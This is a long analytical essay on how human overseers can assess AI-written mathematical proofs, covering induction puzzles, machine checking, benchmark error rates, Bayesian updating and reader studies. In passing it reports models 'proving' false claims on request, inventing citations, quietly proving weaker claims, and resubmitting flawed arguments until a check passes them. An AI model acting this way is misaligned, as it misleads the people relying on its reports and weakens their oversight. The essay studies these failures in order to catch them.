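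Suppose a version of quus matches addition for every total up to 10⁵⁰ and gives 5 for every larger one. A model that has learned quus and a model that has learned addition will both get a billion test sums right if no total exceeds that limit, so the testers can't tell them apart. The quus model will give its first wrong answer when a proof needs a larger total.

In a second version of the example, the numbers are familiar, but the model has learned that 2 + 2 = 4 except on the 1389th line of a proof, where 2 + 2 = 5. Testers could ask it for 2 + 2 a thousand times and find no fault, because the error depends on where the sum occurs. A model could learn a similar exception to the definition of a mathematical object or to a rule of inference. Tanswell and Berg claim that a finite set of training examples is compatible with any answer to the next question, so a model's past reliability makes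 its next answer probable at best. They do not claim that a model follows rules like this one, or any rules.

How likely a model's answer is to be correct, given its test record, depends on what the testers sampled. If a model gets 3,000 randomly chosen sums right, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it errs on at most about one in a thousand sums chosen the same way. They have learned much less about sums that their sampling method would never produce, and a new research problem may require such sums.

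This is a good reason not to accept an argument merely because a reliable model wrote it, but it is no reason to doubt steps that someone has checked. If line 1389 is "2 + 2 = 5", anyone who reads it can see that it is false. The same is true in principle of arguments that use unusual concepts. If a model uses "continuous" in a slightly wrong sense, a careful reader will take the word in its usual sense and can then check whether the next step follows.

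Tanswell and Berg largely accept this, since they allow that "a proof is a proof" if people can check it as they would a traditional one. But they argue that AI-written proofs are harder for people to check, so the possibility of checking complex ones this way is mostly an illusion.

### Whether people are any different

People also learn addition from a finite number of examples. A colleague may have learned quus instead of plus at school, and nobody has tested her on every sum. If the puzzle undermines trust in models, it seems to undermine trust in mathematicians as well.

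Tanswell and Berg reply that they are not raising a general doubt about knowledge, because they think there is specific evidence that models depart from human concepts and that people rarely do. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that when they do understand a term differently, they notice and sort it out. A model is more like an alien intelligence, and already responds in strange and arbitrary ways.

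The puzzle applies to both cases, so only the evidence about models separates them, and some of that evidence is old. Tanswell and Berg mention models that could give the classic proof that √2 is irrational but often failed with √3, √8 or √23, and they also mention GPT-3.5's trouble with sums beyond three digits. They acknowledge that the best models of 2025 did much better. OpenAI's research manuscripts of October 2026 are even further from those failures.

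Models are also less different from people than the comparison suggests, because they learn mathematics from what people have written. Models in the earlier experiment with everyday scenarios made mistakes similar to people's.

Other findings support Tanswell and Berg. In that experiment, the strongest models shared fewer of people's errors, so their remaining mistakes may be less familiar. A collection of partial rules like the one researchers found in Llama 3 could easily give the right answer to most sums but the wrong answer to some unusual ones. However, Llama 3 answered without written working, and nobody knows how far the finding extends to models that write research proofs.

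Tanswell and Berg do not say so, but the reply from shared biology and experience gives an inductive reason to trust a colleague's unchecked lemma, namely that people like her have usually been right about such things. A model's record gives the same kind of reason. The human record is stronger evidence because it is longer and people understand it better, but that difference can change as evidence about models accumulates.

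### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers had a similar argument about ordinary computer programs. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to a finite list of cases and had a computer check them. Duede and Davey's *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* says that there were 1,834 cases and that the computer ran for more than a month. Other accounts give 1,482 cases.

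Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician had seen a proof of the four-color theorem, and that none was likely to. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a person can grasp and verify it as a whole. As Duede and Davey explain, he held that belief in the theorem also depended on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. People can support that premise only by experience, as they would the claim that a thermometer is reliable. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that many traditional proofs depend on a similar premise, that the people who did the calculations did them correctly.

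Later mathematical practice has been closer to Detlefsen and Luker's view. Mathematicians largely accept the computer proof, and Georges Gonthier has since produced a formal version. They also accept the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the building blocks of symmetry. Easwaran puts its proof at around 10,000 pages. No one person has been able to follow all of it, so it would fail a strict requirement of surveyability.

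A surveyable proof can also be wrong. Any mathematician could read Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof of the four-colour theorem from start to finish, but Fallis notes that nobody found the error for eleven years.

But the acceptance of Appel and Haken's program does not carry over to language models. Duede and Davey follow the philosopher Tyler Burge, who compared the program to a mathematician's memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma this morning uses it without first testing her memory. Burge thought people may rely on a program in the same way if it carries out their own reasoning for them and they have no reason to think it is malfunctioning. Appel and Haken could in principle say at any moment which case the computer was examining and what it was doing with that case. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent.

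A neural network is not transparent in this sense. Duede and Davey imagine one trained to recognise which cases four colours can handle. It has never made a mistake, and it approves all 1,834 cases in about a minute. That would be strong evidence for the theorem, but only the kind that a good track record provides, because nobody could say what procedure the network had carried out.

### A transparent checker after an opaque model

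Duede and Davey conclude that the model can remain opaque as long as a transparent program checks its output. The model must write a formal proof, which a proof checker then examines line by line. The checker is transparent in that a person could say what it is doing at any point, such as checking whether inference 15,435 correctly applies a standard rule of logic. If the checker finds no error, people can know that the theorem is true, even if nobody understands how the model found the proof and the proof is too long for anyone to read. If the model states the theorem without a proof, people can judge it only by the model's track record.

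This arrangement deals with the example of line 1389 as well as anything can. Nobody can look up what a network will do with 2 + 2 on that line, but people wrote the checker's code and can read it to see that it contains no exception for line 1389. Tanswell and Berg still have doubts about machine checking, chiefly because a model may first have to translate the argument into the checker's language and could mistranslate it.

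Sometimes the check is so simple that it makes no difference where the argument came from. Duede and Davey describe a search for large cap sets. In eight dimensions, a cap set is a collection of points, each with eight coordinates equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The largest previously known had 496 points. A language model wrote programs to construct larger ones, other software scored the programs and fed the results back, and one program eventually produced a cap set of 512 points.

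A short program can check the set almost instantly by taking each of the 130,816 pairs of points, working out the one point that would complete a forbidden triple, and confirming that this point is not in the set. The check does not depend on what led the model to write the program that built the set.

### The steps nobody checked

Few arguments get such a complete check. Easwaran accepts that mathematicians usually examine only some of a paper's steps, and says what matters is that a specialist could examine the rest. Tanswell and Berg cite research in which referees looked at the overall idea of a proof and asked whether the author had used suitable tools, although some eye-tracking studies suggest mathematicians do read line by line.

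The mathematical community has decades to find an error, so it is important to them that a specialist could check a step. That possibility is of little use to an overseer who must decide this week. Until someone checks the step, the overseer's confidence in it depends on the author, as it would if the proof were not transferable.

Relying on the author can be reasonable. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists may believe the results of a computer simulation that is too long to check step by step if the process that produced them is reliable. They list four sources of support for reliability: verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. An overseer could look for similar support for the unchecked steps of an AI-written proof. That support would have to concern steps of the same kind, since a good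 record on competition problems is weak evidence that the AI can do a long calculation correctly in an unfamiliar field.

How an argument was produced also affects which steps a reader can safely skip. A reader of an experienced mathematician's paper may study the main lemma closely and skim the routine calculations, because experts seldom get those badly wrong. That habit relies on knowledge of human authors, so extending it to a model requires separate evidence. Someone reading for the main idea can easily miss a sign error like the one in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscript.

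An overseer should therefore ask which steps a person or a transparent program has checked. It no longer matters that a model wrote those steps. For the rest, the overseer needs to know how often that model gets such steps wrong.

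## How often AI-written arguments are wrong, and how a check changes the odds

In October 2026, thirty expert reviewers graded AI-written solutions to ten research problems in mathematics. The best system solved nine, a leading model working alone solved seven, and a system built on a freely downloadable model solved none. On theorems from Euclid, the newest models made no errors that an AI judge could find. AI-written arguments have no single error rate, so an overseer has to start from the rate for similar systems on similar work and adjust it for each check the argument passes.

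### Research problems

The best evidence on research mathematics comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems that they have solved but not yet published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues set the first ten questions in *First Proof* (February 2026). The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the models collectively solved at least six, but nobody graded the solutions formally and some were almost impossible to vet. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had to reassess one attempt that had at first seemed likely to be correct.

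For the second batch, the organisers ran four systems themselves and recruited about 30 referees, who did not know which system wrote each solution. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 solutions, each reviewed by at least two referees. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. One of the systems, ProofCouncil, is software that calls AI models many times and organises their work. Its developers report in *ProofCouncil* (2026) that six of its nine solutions passed, one needed major revisions and the referees rejected two. A technical fault prevented a tenth solution.

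The organisers tested five systems on a third batch of problems in early October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answering directly, solved seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the harness MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), ProofCouncil and MerLean both use GPT-6 Astra among their models. Since systems that share a model can score so differently, an overseer needs the record of the whole system, not just that of the model.

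This time a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank one scored zero. Siege declined five of the problems and scored three out of ten. That score understates how reliable its arguments were, because an overseer would have received only five, of which three were correct.

Ten problems are too few to measure an error rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of research problems, three failures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The sample wasn't random, because the organisers of the second batch wanted problems that no standard approach would solve. They tested the candidates on several models beforehand, and those models solved none of the final ten, so failure rates may be lower on more routine research questions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also warns against pooling the second and third batches, because both the problems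 and the scoring changed.

How researchers select proofs can greatly change the error rate. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for AI graders from the same 39 second-batch solutions, dropping those from one especially error-prone system and keeping only those on which the referees agreed. Of the 16 left, 13 were flawed, with 24 separate errors between them.

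### Familiar theorems

Error rates are much lower on well-known material. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) compared AI and human proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The models could cite only definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions. An AI judge looked for logical defects, and a further check tested for contradictions in the geometry, such as a point in two places at once. Two human experts then reviewed every proof that these checks faulted, and a sample of the proofs that took a different route from the human one.

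In three runs, Claude Opus 4.6 made errors in 1.5 to 2.2 per cent of its proofs. Automated checks found no errors in one run each of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Even if the checks missed nothing, zero errors in 465 proofs would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. The theorems are also more than two thousand years old, and the models' training data almost certainly included proofs of them.

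The propositions that Opus got wrong were harder than average. Their human proofs averaged 755 words, compared with 153 for propositions where Opus cited exactly the same earlier results as the human proof. Opus got every proposition right in at least one of three runs, so comparing repeated attempts could have exposed many of its mistakes.

The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems fall between Euclid's proofs and research mathematics in difficulty. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both harnesses tested, while the weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. A different leading model audited each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the audits.

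| System | Task and date | Judges | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | First Proof, June 2026 | Expert referees | 3 of 9 submitted |
| ProofCouncil | First Proof, October 2026 | Expert referees | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | First Proof, October 2026 | Expert referees | 3 of 10 |
| Siege (Claude Opus 5.5) | First Proof, October 2026 | Expert referees | 2 of 5 submitted |
| Humanize (Kimi K3) | First Proof, October 2026 | Expert referees | 10 of 10 |
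| Claude Opus 4.6 | Euclid, November 2026 | AI judge, then two experts | 26 of 1,395 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Euclid, November 2026 | AI judge | 0 of 465 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Euclid, November 2026 | AI judge | 0 of 465 |

### Why known errors are only a minimum

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 appears to have a far better record than the First Proof systems. The company withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4 per cent) over a sign error. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs, and they call such repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

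Those 17 cases are the errors people had found within four days. To calculate an error rate, an overseer would need to know how many manuscripts experts had read closely by then. If they had read all 722, the rate would be 2.4 per cent, but if they had read 100, it would be 17 per cent. The count is a minimum because it excludes any flaws in unread manuscripts.

OpenAI had also chosen what to release, publishing results on fewer than a tenth of the problems it gave the model. The rate among the published manuscripts therefore depends on how well the company filtered out failures. A reader who gives a similar model one problem gets an unfiltered answer.

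### Asking for a proof of something false

People often ask a model to prove a claim that they only hope is true. BrokenMath, a 2025 test, measured how often models "prove" such claims when they are false. Koren (2026) reports in *Theorist Toolbox* that the strongest model tested did so for about 29 per cent of the false statements, and that countermeasures reduced this behaviour without eliminating it.

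That figure is now more than a year old, and newer evidence shows that models can recognise false claims. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra audited formal versions of theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal and found that seven of the papers had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Leech and colleagues also note that 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results were counterexamples, so the model had not just tried to confirm whatever it was given.

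However, the auditors had asked for mistakes, and an open problem can be answered either way. A user who writes "prove that" pushes the model harder toward one answer. An overseer can test for this by asking separately for a proof of the claim and a proof of its opposite. If the model supplies both with equal confidence, at least one is wrong.

### Kinds of error

Most errors in AI-written arguments also occur in human ones. They differ in how much a reader can notice without redoing the mathematics.

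| Error | Short example | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | "By Lemma 4.2 of Smith (2019)", when that paper has no such lemma | Yes, for anyone who looks it up |
| Premise slipped in unproved | "It is well known that every continuous function has a slope somewhere", which is false | Sometimes, in phrases such as "well known" |
| Special case treated as general | *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for *n* = 0 to 39, "so it is always prime"; for *n* = 40 it is 41² | Sometimes, when examples replace an argument for every *n* |
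| Sign or constant error | From −2*x* < 6 to *x* < −3, instead of *x* > −3 | None in the wording |
| Proof of a weaker claim | A request for infinitely many primes ending in 7 gets a proof that there are infinitely many primes | Yes, on comparing the last line with the request |

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes several of these failures in research-level work, based on the problem-setters' comments on the first First Proof batch. On a question in algebraic topology, models cited nonexistent lemmas, and at least one run seems to have invented a whole paper. On another question, some runs replaced the polynomials in the problem with a simpler, already understood family and solved the resulting problem instead.

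A premise that the model adds without proof can decide the answer to the whole question. One problem asked whether two probability distributions from quantum field theory assign probability zero to the same events, which they do not. The model assumed a related equivalence that is false in three dimensions, called it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and validly deduced the wrong answer from it.

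To see how common such premises are, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those in the original test. They confirmed no invented citations, but every proof relied on at least one important unjustified claim. A search for phrases such as "clearly" and "standard argument", followed by an AI judge, caught the problem in four of the eight. In the others, the model had typically applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold, so the wording showed no sign of the problem.

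A model can also treat a special case as general in a subtler way. In a geometry problem, one model showed that it could smooth a surface near each corner but never checked that the separate smoothings fitted together. Every local step was correct, and the proof looked complete. A prompt in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) is meant to catch such gaps by making the model try to break its own solution with boundary, equality and off-by-one cases before it writes the final version.

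Referees of the second First Proof batch repeatedly found that solutions treated routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Abouzaid and colleagues add that some solutions cited papers that did not contain the results they were cited for. An overseer should be suspicious when a long argument becomes brief where the problem is difficult.

Poor citations are a weaker sign of error. Reviewers of the third batch found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, but seven of the ten were correct. At least three correct solutions therefore had inadequate citations.

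A polished presentation is not good evidence that an argument is correct. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, found that models often write elegant-looking but incorrect proofs when they fail to solve a problem. Koren compared three ways of using Claude Opus 4.8 on one problem in economic theory, and the output that looked most finished had been verified the least. The roughest-looking output had its unproved claims marked.

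### How length compounds error

Even a very reliable writer will usually make a mistake somewhere in a long enough argument. If each of *n* steps is correct with probability *r*, and errors in different steps are independent, then the whole argument is correct with probability *r*ⁿ. At 99 per cent reliability per step, that probability is about 37 per cent for 100 steps and less than 1 per cent for 500. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting all 100 steps right, the writer can make only about one error in every 2,000 steps on average.

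Steps in real arguments vary in difficulty and are not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that an argument has 95 routine steps that are each 99.99 per cent reliable and five hard ones that are each 80 per cent reliable. The average reliability per step is still about 99 per cent, but the chance that every step is right is about 32 per cent. Checking all the routine steps would barely change that chance, whereas checking the five hard ones perfectly would raise it to 99 per cent.

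Dependence between steps usually makes more proofs entirely correct than if the same number of errors were scattered. For example, a model that misunderstands a definition may make ten errors in one proof and none in the next. An error may also be repairable, like the 14 that OpenAI fixed. The formula gives the chance that the text is flawless, but the theorem may well be true even if the text has a flaw.

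### Updating on a check

How much confidence a passed check should add depends on how the check treats flawed arguments as well as sound ones. Let *p* be the probability, before the check, that the argument is sound. Let *a* be the share of sound arguments that the check passes, and let *f* be its false acceptance rate, the share of flawed arguments that it passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an argument is sound after it has passed is

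*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose, for illustration, that 700 of 1,000 arguments are sound, so *p* is 70 per cent, and that a check passes 95 per cent of sound arguments and 30 per cent of flawed ones. It then passes 665 sound arguments and 90 flawed ones, so a pass raises confidence that an argument is sound from 70 to about 88 per cent (665 of 755). Of the 245 arguments that fail, 35 are sound, so a failure lowers that confidence to about 14 per cent.

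Suppose the arguments that passed go to a second check with the same rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first's. It passes about 632 of the 665 sound arguments and 27 of the 90 flawed ones, which raises confidence to about 96 per cent. But if the second check makes the same mistakes as the first, it passes all 755 again and confidence stays at 88 per cent. In an intermediate case, the second check passes 95 per cent of the sound arguments and 80 per cent of the flawed ones, and confidence rises only to about 90 per cent.

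How often a check passes flawed arguments usually matters more than how often it rejects sound ones. If the check passed every sound argument but also 30 per cent of flawed ones, a pass would again leave confidence at about 89 per cent. If it passed 95 per cent of sound arguments and only 5 per cent of flawed ones, a single pass would raise confidence to about 98 per cent, more than two independent passes of the original check would. Researchers have to measure the false acceptance rate on arguments they already know to be flawed, and it can differ between kinds of error. For example, a program that looks up citations may catch most invented papers but no sign errors. Checking only the steps also does nothing to reduce doubt about the premises.

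The starting probability matters just as much. With the original check, a pass raises a starting probability of 98 per cent, roughly Opus 4.6's score on Euclid, to 99.4 per cent. It raises a starting probability of 10 per cent, which might be reasonable for a weak model on a research problem, to only 26 per cent.

It is hard to establish that a check is independent when the writer and the checkers are similar AI models, because they may find the same false step plausible. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026) presents a proof developed mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, which a collaborator then audited twice with Claude Opus 5. The paper treats agreement among the AI systems as a reason for further checking and says that their audits did not replace a human one. A human audit may not check every step either. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* examines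 the evidence for ten proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026, without claiming to reconstruct every line. It recommends that readers find out which arguments an auditor reconstructed and which results the auditor accepted from the literature.

A pass is also weaker evidence if the writer can keep trying. Suppose a model rewrites a flawed argument until the illustrative check accepts it, every version is still flawed, and the check judges each version independently. The chance that at least one of the first five versions passes is 83 per cent. Nearly every sound argument will also have passed within five attempts, so an overseer who sees only the accepted version should raise their confidence that the argument is sound from 70 to about 74 per cent, instead of to 88. They therefore need to know how many versions the model submitted.

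## Reading the argument yourself

An overseer usually starts by reading the argument. Research mathematicians reliably reject short proofs that contain a plainly false statement, but they often disagree about gaps. Readers with less training miss many outright errors as well.

### How mathematicians check a proof

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged short proofs in number theory. He presented four as students' work and up to four more as journal submissions. Seven of the eight began with the proof's structure. They worked out, for example, whether the author was assuming the opposite of the claim to reach a contradiction, and whether the opening assumptions suited that plan. Then they went through the proof line by line.

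Weber counted 225 times that a mathematician read a statement that needed to follow from earlier ones. The mathematicians accepted 122 of these statements immediately, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. In the other 77 cases they hesitated and then found a reason to accept the statement. Only 15 of those reasons amounted to a proof of the statement, while 33 were informal arguments and 19 rested on examples alone, in two cases on a single example. One mathematician had to judge whether a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 can be a perfect square. He tried the squares of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 24, saw only remainders of 0 and 1, and moved on.

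The mathematicians also considered who wrote the proof. Four said that they would assume an odd-looking step in a student's proof was wrong, but would work harder to make sense of one in a colleague's. This habit can mislead readers of AI-written proofs, which tend to look like a colleague's work whether or not they deserve the same patience.

Weber's mathematicians mostly agreed, but other experiments have produced more disagreement. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock had 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates judge six short proofs. One proof relied on the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected the proof, compared with 55 per cent of the undergraduates.

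The mathematicians disagreed about proofs that had no such obvious mistake. They split six to six on one, and five of the 12 rejected another that education researchers had put forward as correct. Some disliked the presentation, while others had mathematical objections, such as that the author used properties of the number *e* without defining it.

Inglis and Alcock thought that some mathematicians might have missed problems that others saw, or that mathematicians might apply different standards. Their larger 2013 study with Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber supports the idea of different standards. In it, 109 mathematicians disagreed substantially about a purported proof in calculus, and those who had accepted it usually kept their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

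Experts agree much more often about familiar kinds of proof. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98 per cent accepted two textbook proofs and rejected an argument from examples. Only 62 per cent accepted a proof that relied on a computer, and 39 per cent accepted one that consisted of a picture.

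When an expert says a proof is invalid, an overseer should therefore ask whether the expert found a false statement or a missing reason. An author can often supply a missing reason, but a false statement may make the whole argument fail.

All these proofs were short, and longer ones are harder to check. Greiffenhagen, who drew on 95 interviews with mathematics journal editors, writes that checking a proof is surprisingly difficult and that the published literature contains many mistakes.

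### Line by line, or for the main idea

Mathematicians often say that they look at the big picture before the details. Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine mathematicians and distinguished two ways of reading, zooming in and zooming out. Readers zoom in to fill the gap between each statement and the next, and zoom out to consider whether whole blocks of the argument, each treated as a single step, fit together.

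Inglis and Alcock tested this by tracking participants' eye movements. Someone who skims a proof before studying it should reach the last line early. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, and the undergraduates about two-thirds of the way through. One mathematician said afterwards that she normally scans a proof before reading it, but her eye movements showed no initial scan.

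Two studies make it look increasingly likely that experts describe their own reading habits inaccurately. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences between eye movements when people read to understand a proof and when they read to check one, so the mathematicians in the interviews were probably not just describing a different kind of reading. *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) recorded experts reading entire research papers and again found no evidence of skimming, so the lack of skimming in earlier recordings was probably not due to the proofs being too short to need an overview.

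However, eye movements don't show what a reader is thinking. The mathematicians in Weber's study could often identify the plan of a proof from its opening lines, without first skimming to the end. So a reader can keep the main idea in mind while reading the text in order.

The main difference between the mathematicians and the students was that the mathematicians looked from one line to another about 50 per cent more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines, and especially where a line needed an unstated reason. Both groups spent about the same time on formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which express most of the logic. An overseer who checks the algebra in an AI-written proof but hurries past each "hence" is reading more like the students.

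### How people judge arguments from AI

Many overseers are not specialists, and they usually know that an AI system wrote the argument. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position using hard two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

In one experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Their first answers were right 55 per cent of the time, and their answers after the discussion 71 per cent. They would have scored 75 per cent by copying the model's answers.

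Half of the participants had also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the discussion. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, it matters to overseers, who read an argument largely to catch the model's mistakes.

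In another experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's reasoned answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They were right about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the model. AI-written suggestions about what to look up did not help. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and scored 73 per cent. Two of them did better than all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but seeing the model's answers gave the freelancers no clear advantage.

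The research also made people more confident in the model's wrong answers, despite a bonus for answering correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants counted every claim they could confirm as support for the conclusion. A faulty legal argument may cite four real rules correctly and misapply a fifth. A reader who looks up the four will trust the argument more, although none of them was in doubt.

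A more capable model can make it harder for readers to judge an answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Khan and colleagues assigned models to argue for right or wrong answers. Human and AI judges agreed more often with stronger models, so the judges became less accurate. Training that rewards human approval therefore calls for caution, because people can be persuaded to approve a wrong answer. But these models argued for the side they were given, so the experiment didn't measure how often a model trained for approval misleads people without being asked to.

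The name on an argument also affects how people read it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people short comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. Different groups saw the same comments with different labels and rated how logical each comment was, from 1 to 5.

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
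|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy scored about the same under every label. People were slightly harsher with no label than with the AI label, so the AI label did not make them unusually harsh. A label that put a human first made them lenient, and they also spent less time on the task. An overseer who receives an AI-written argument under a colleague's name should find out how much of it the colleague checked.

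Emotional wording can also hide bad reasoning, though the measured effect is modest. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 fallacious arguments and had AI models write 800 versions of them in more emotional language. People recognised about 91 per cent of the originals as fallacious and 86 per cent of the emotional versions. Their score for naming the right fallacy fell by about 14.5 per cent.

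Some of that drop may have occurred because the rewriting changed or removed the original fallacy in a few arguments. In a preliminary test of eight models, it preserved the original reasoning in only 89 per cent of cases. There were also no sound arguments for comparison. The finding has little bearing on proofs about prime numbers, but it matters more for arguments that a medicine or a power station is safe, which can easily include stories and loaded words.

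### Believable conclusions

Readers also tend to judge an argument valid because they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. This helps explain why a reader might accept the argument that John Paul II must be a pope because he lives at the Vatican.

In experiments from 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. People accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but only 10 per cent when it was not. They also rejected more valid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable, accepting 56 per cent of them compared with 89 per cent when it was believable. In 2014 Janie Brisson and colleagues reported that this effect, called belief bias, is stronger when the reasoning is more difficult.

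This is a problem for anyone reading a hard proof of a theorem that most specialists already expect to be true. Weber's mathematicians ran a related risk when they accepted steps because of examples, which can make a statement believable without showing that it follows from the lines above it. A reader can guard against belief bias by keeping the form of a step and changing its content, as in the argument about basketballs and the Earth, which has the same form as the one about the pope.

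### Whether AI-written proofs are harder to check

Tanswell and Berg argue that checking an AI-written proof is harder than checking a human one. They borrow from the writer Cory Doctorow the contrast between a centaur, a person who thinks with a machine's help, and a "reverse centaur", in which the machine does the thinking and a person watches for mistakes. People are poor at that kind of watching, which is also what a driver has to do when supervising a self-driving car.

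Tanswell and Berg say that a model can make mistakes anywhere in an argument, even in standard passages that any competent mathematician would get right.

The evidence is mixed on whether a reader's usual habits are enough to catch errors in AI-written arguments. First Proof's referees often found that AI solutions gave too little justification at the hardest steps, which an experienced reader would check anyway. But invented lemmas and sign errors can appear in passages that a reader would normally skim.

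Good style is also a weaker sign of good mathematics than it was. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, and that "AI has broken that signal". Tests in which models wrote elegant but incorrect proofs support him. However, style was only ever a shortcut for deciding how closely to read. Without it, referees need more time, but a false line does not look any more true to someone who checks every line.

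Tanswell and Berg claim that checking becomes harder as models improve, because readers stop paying attention when errors are rare. They concede that the general claim behind this, that people are bad at finding errors in proofs, is too broad to test directly. The experiments described above don't settle whether readers pay less attention when errors are rare, because none of them varied the error rate. Half of the comments shown by Nahar and colleagues contained fallacies, a quarter of the model answers used by Recchia and colleagues were wrong, and Chen and colleagues used only arguments that had started out fallacious.

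Even if attention does fade, the arguments that readers accept may still become more reliable. Suppose that readers accept every sound proof. If 30 per cent of one model's proofs are flawed and an alert reader misses a fifth of the flawed ones, about 8 per cent of the accepted proofs are flawed. If only 2 per cent of a better model's proofs are flawed but a bored reader misses three-fifths of them, the figure is about 1.2 per cent.

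Reading helps much less with the better model, lowering the share of flawed proofs from 2 per cent to 1.2. An overseer who cannot tolerate the remaining risk would probably gain more from a different kind of check than from more reading. An overseer who reads many arguments can also test their own attention by having a colleague mix in a few with planted errors.

Testing Tanswell and Berg's claim would require giving experts comparable human and AI-written proofs and counting the errors they find in each, which none of these experiments did. But Tanswell and Berg are right that testing differs from use. People who test models usually know the right answer in advance, whereas an overseer with a new proof often has nothing to compare it with.

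### A procedure for reading

These studies and the record of AI errors suggest five things to do when reading an AI-written argument, though none of the studies tested a complete procedure.

1. Restate the claim in your own words before reading the proof, including every case it covers and every condition it sets. Models sometimes prove something weaker than the user requested.
2. Try small and extreme cases, both of the claim and of any general statement in the proof. Choose cases that might fail. The undergraduates who accepted the false statement about remainders could have refuted it with 9.
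3. Look up every citation. Confirm that the result exists and that its conditions hold here, since models have misapplied real theorems as well as inventing false ones.
4. For each step, write down anything that must be true for it to follow but that the text leaves out. Inglis and Alcock suggest teaching students to do this, because experts seem to do it and students do it less.
5. Put the text away and try to derive the hardest step yourself. The freelancers who read GPT-4's answer before doing their research tended to become more confident in it even when it was wrong, and working without the text makes it harder to be led in the same way.

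Suppose that a chatbot has produced the following proof about perfect squares, which are numbers such as 1, 4, 9 and 16.

> **Claim.** If *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers and *ab* is a perfect square, then *a* and *b* are both perfect squares.
>
> 1. Let *ab* = *c*², and write *c* as a product of primes.
> 2. Each prime appears twice as often in *c*² as in *c*, so each prime appears an even number of times in *ab*.
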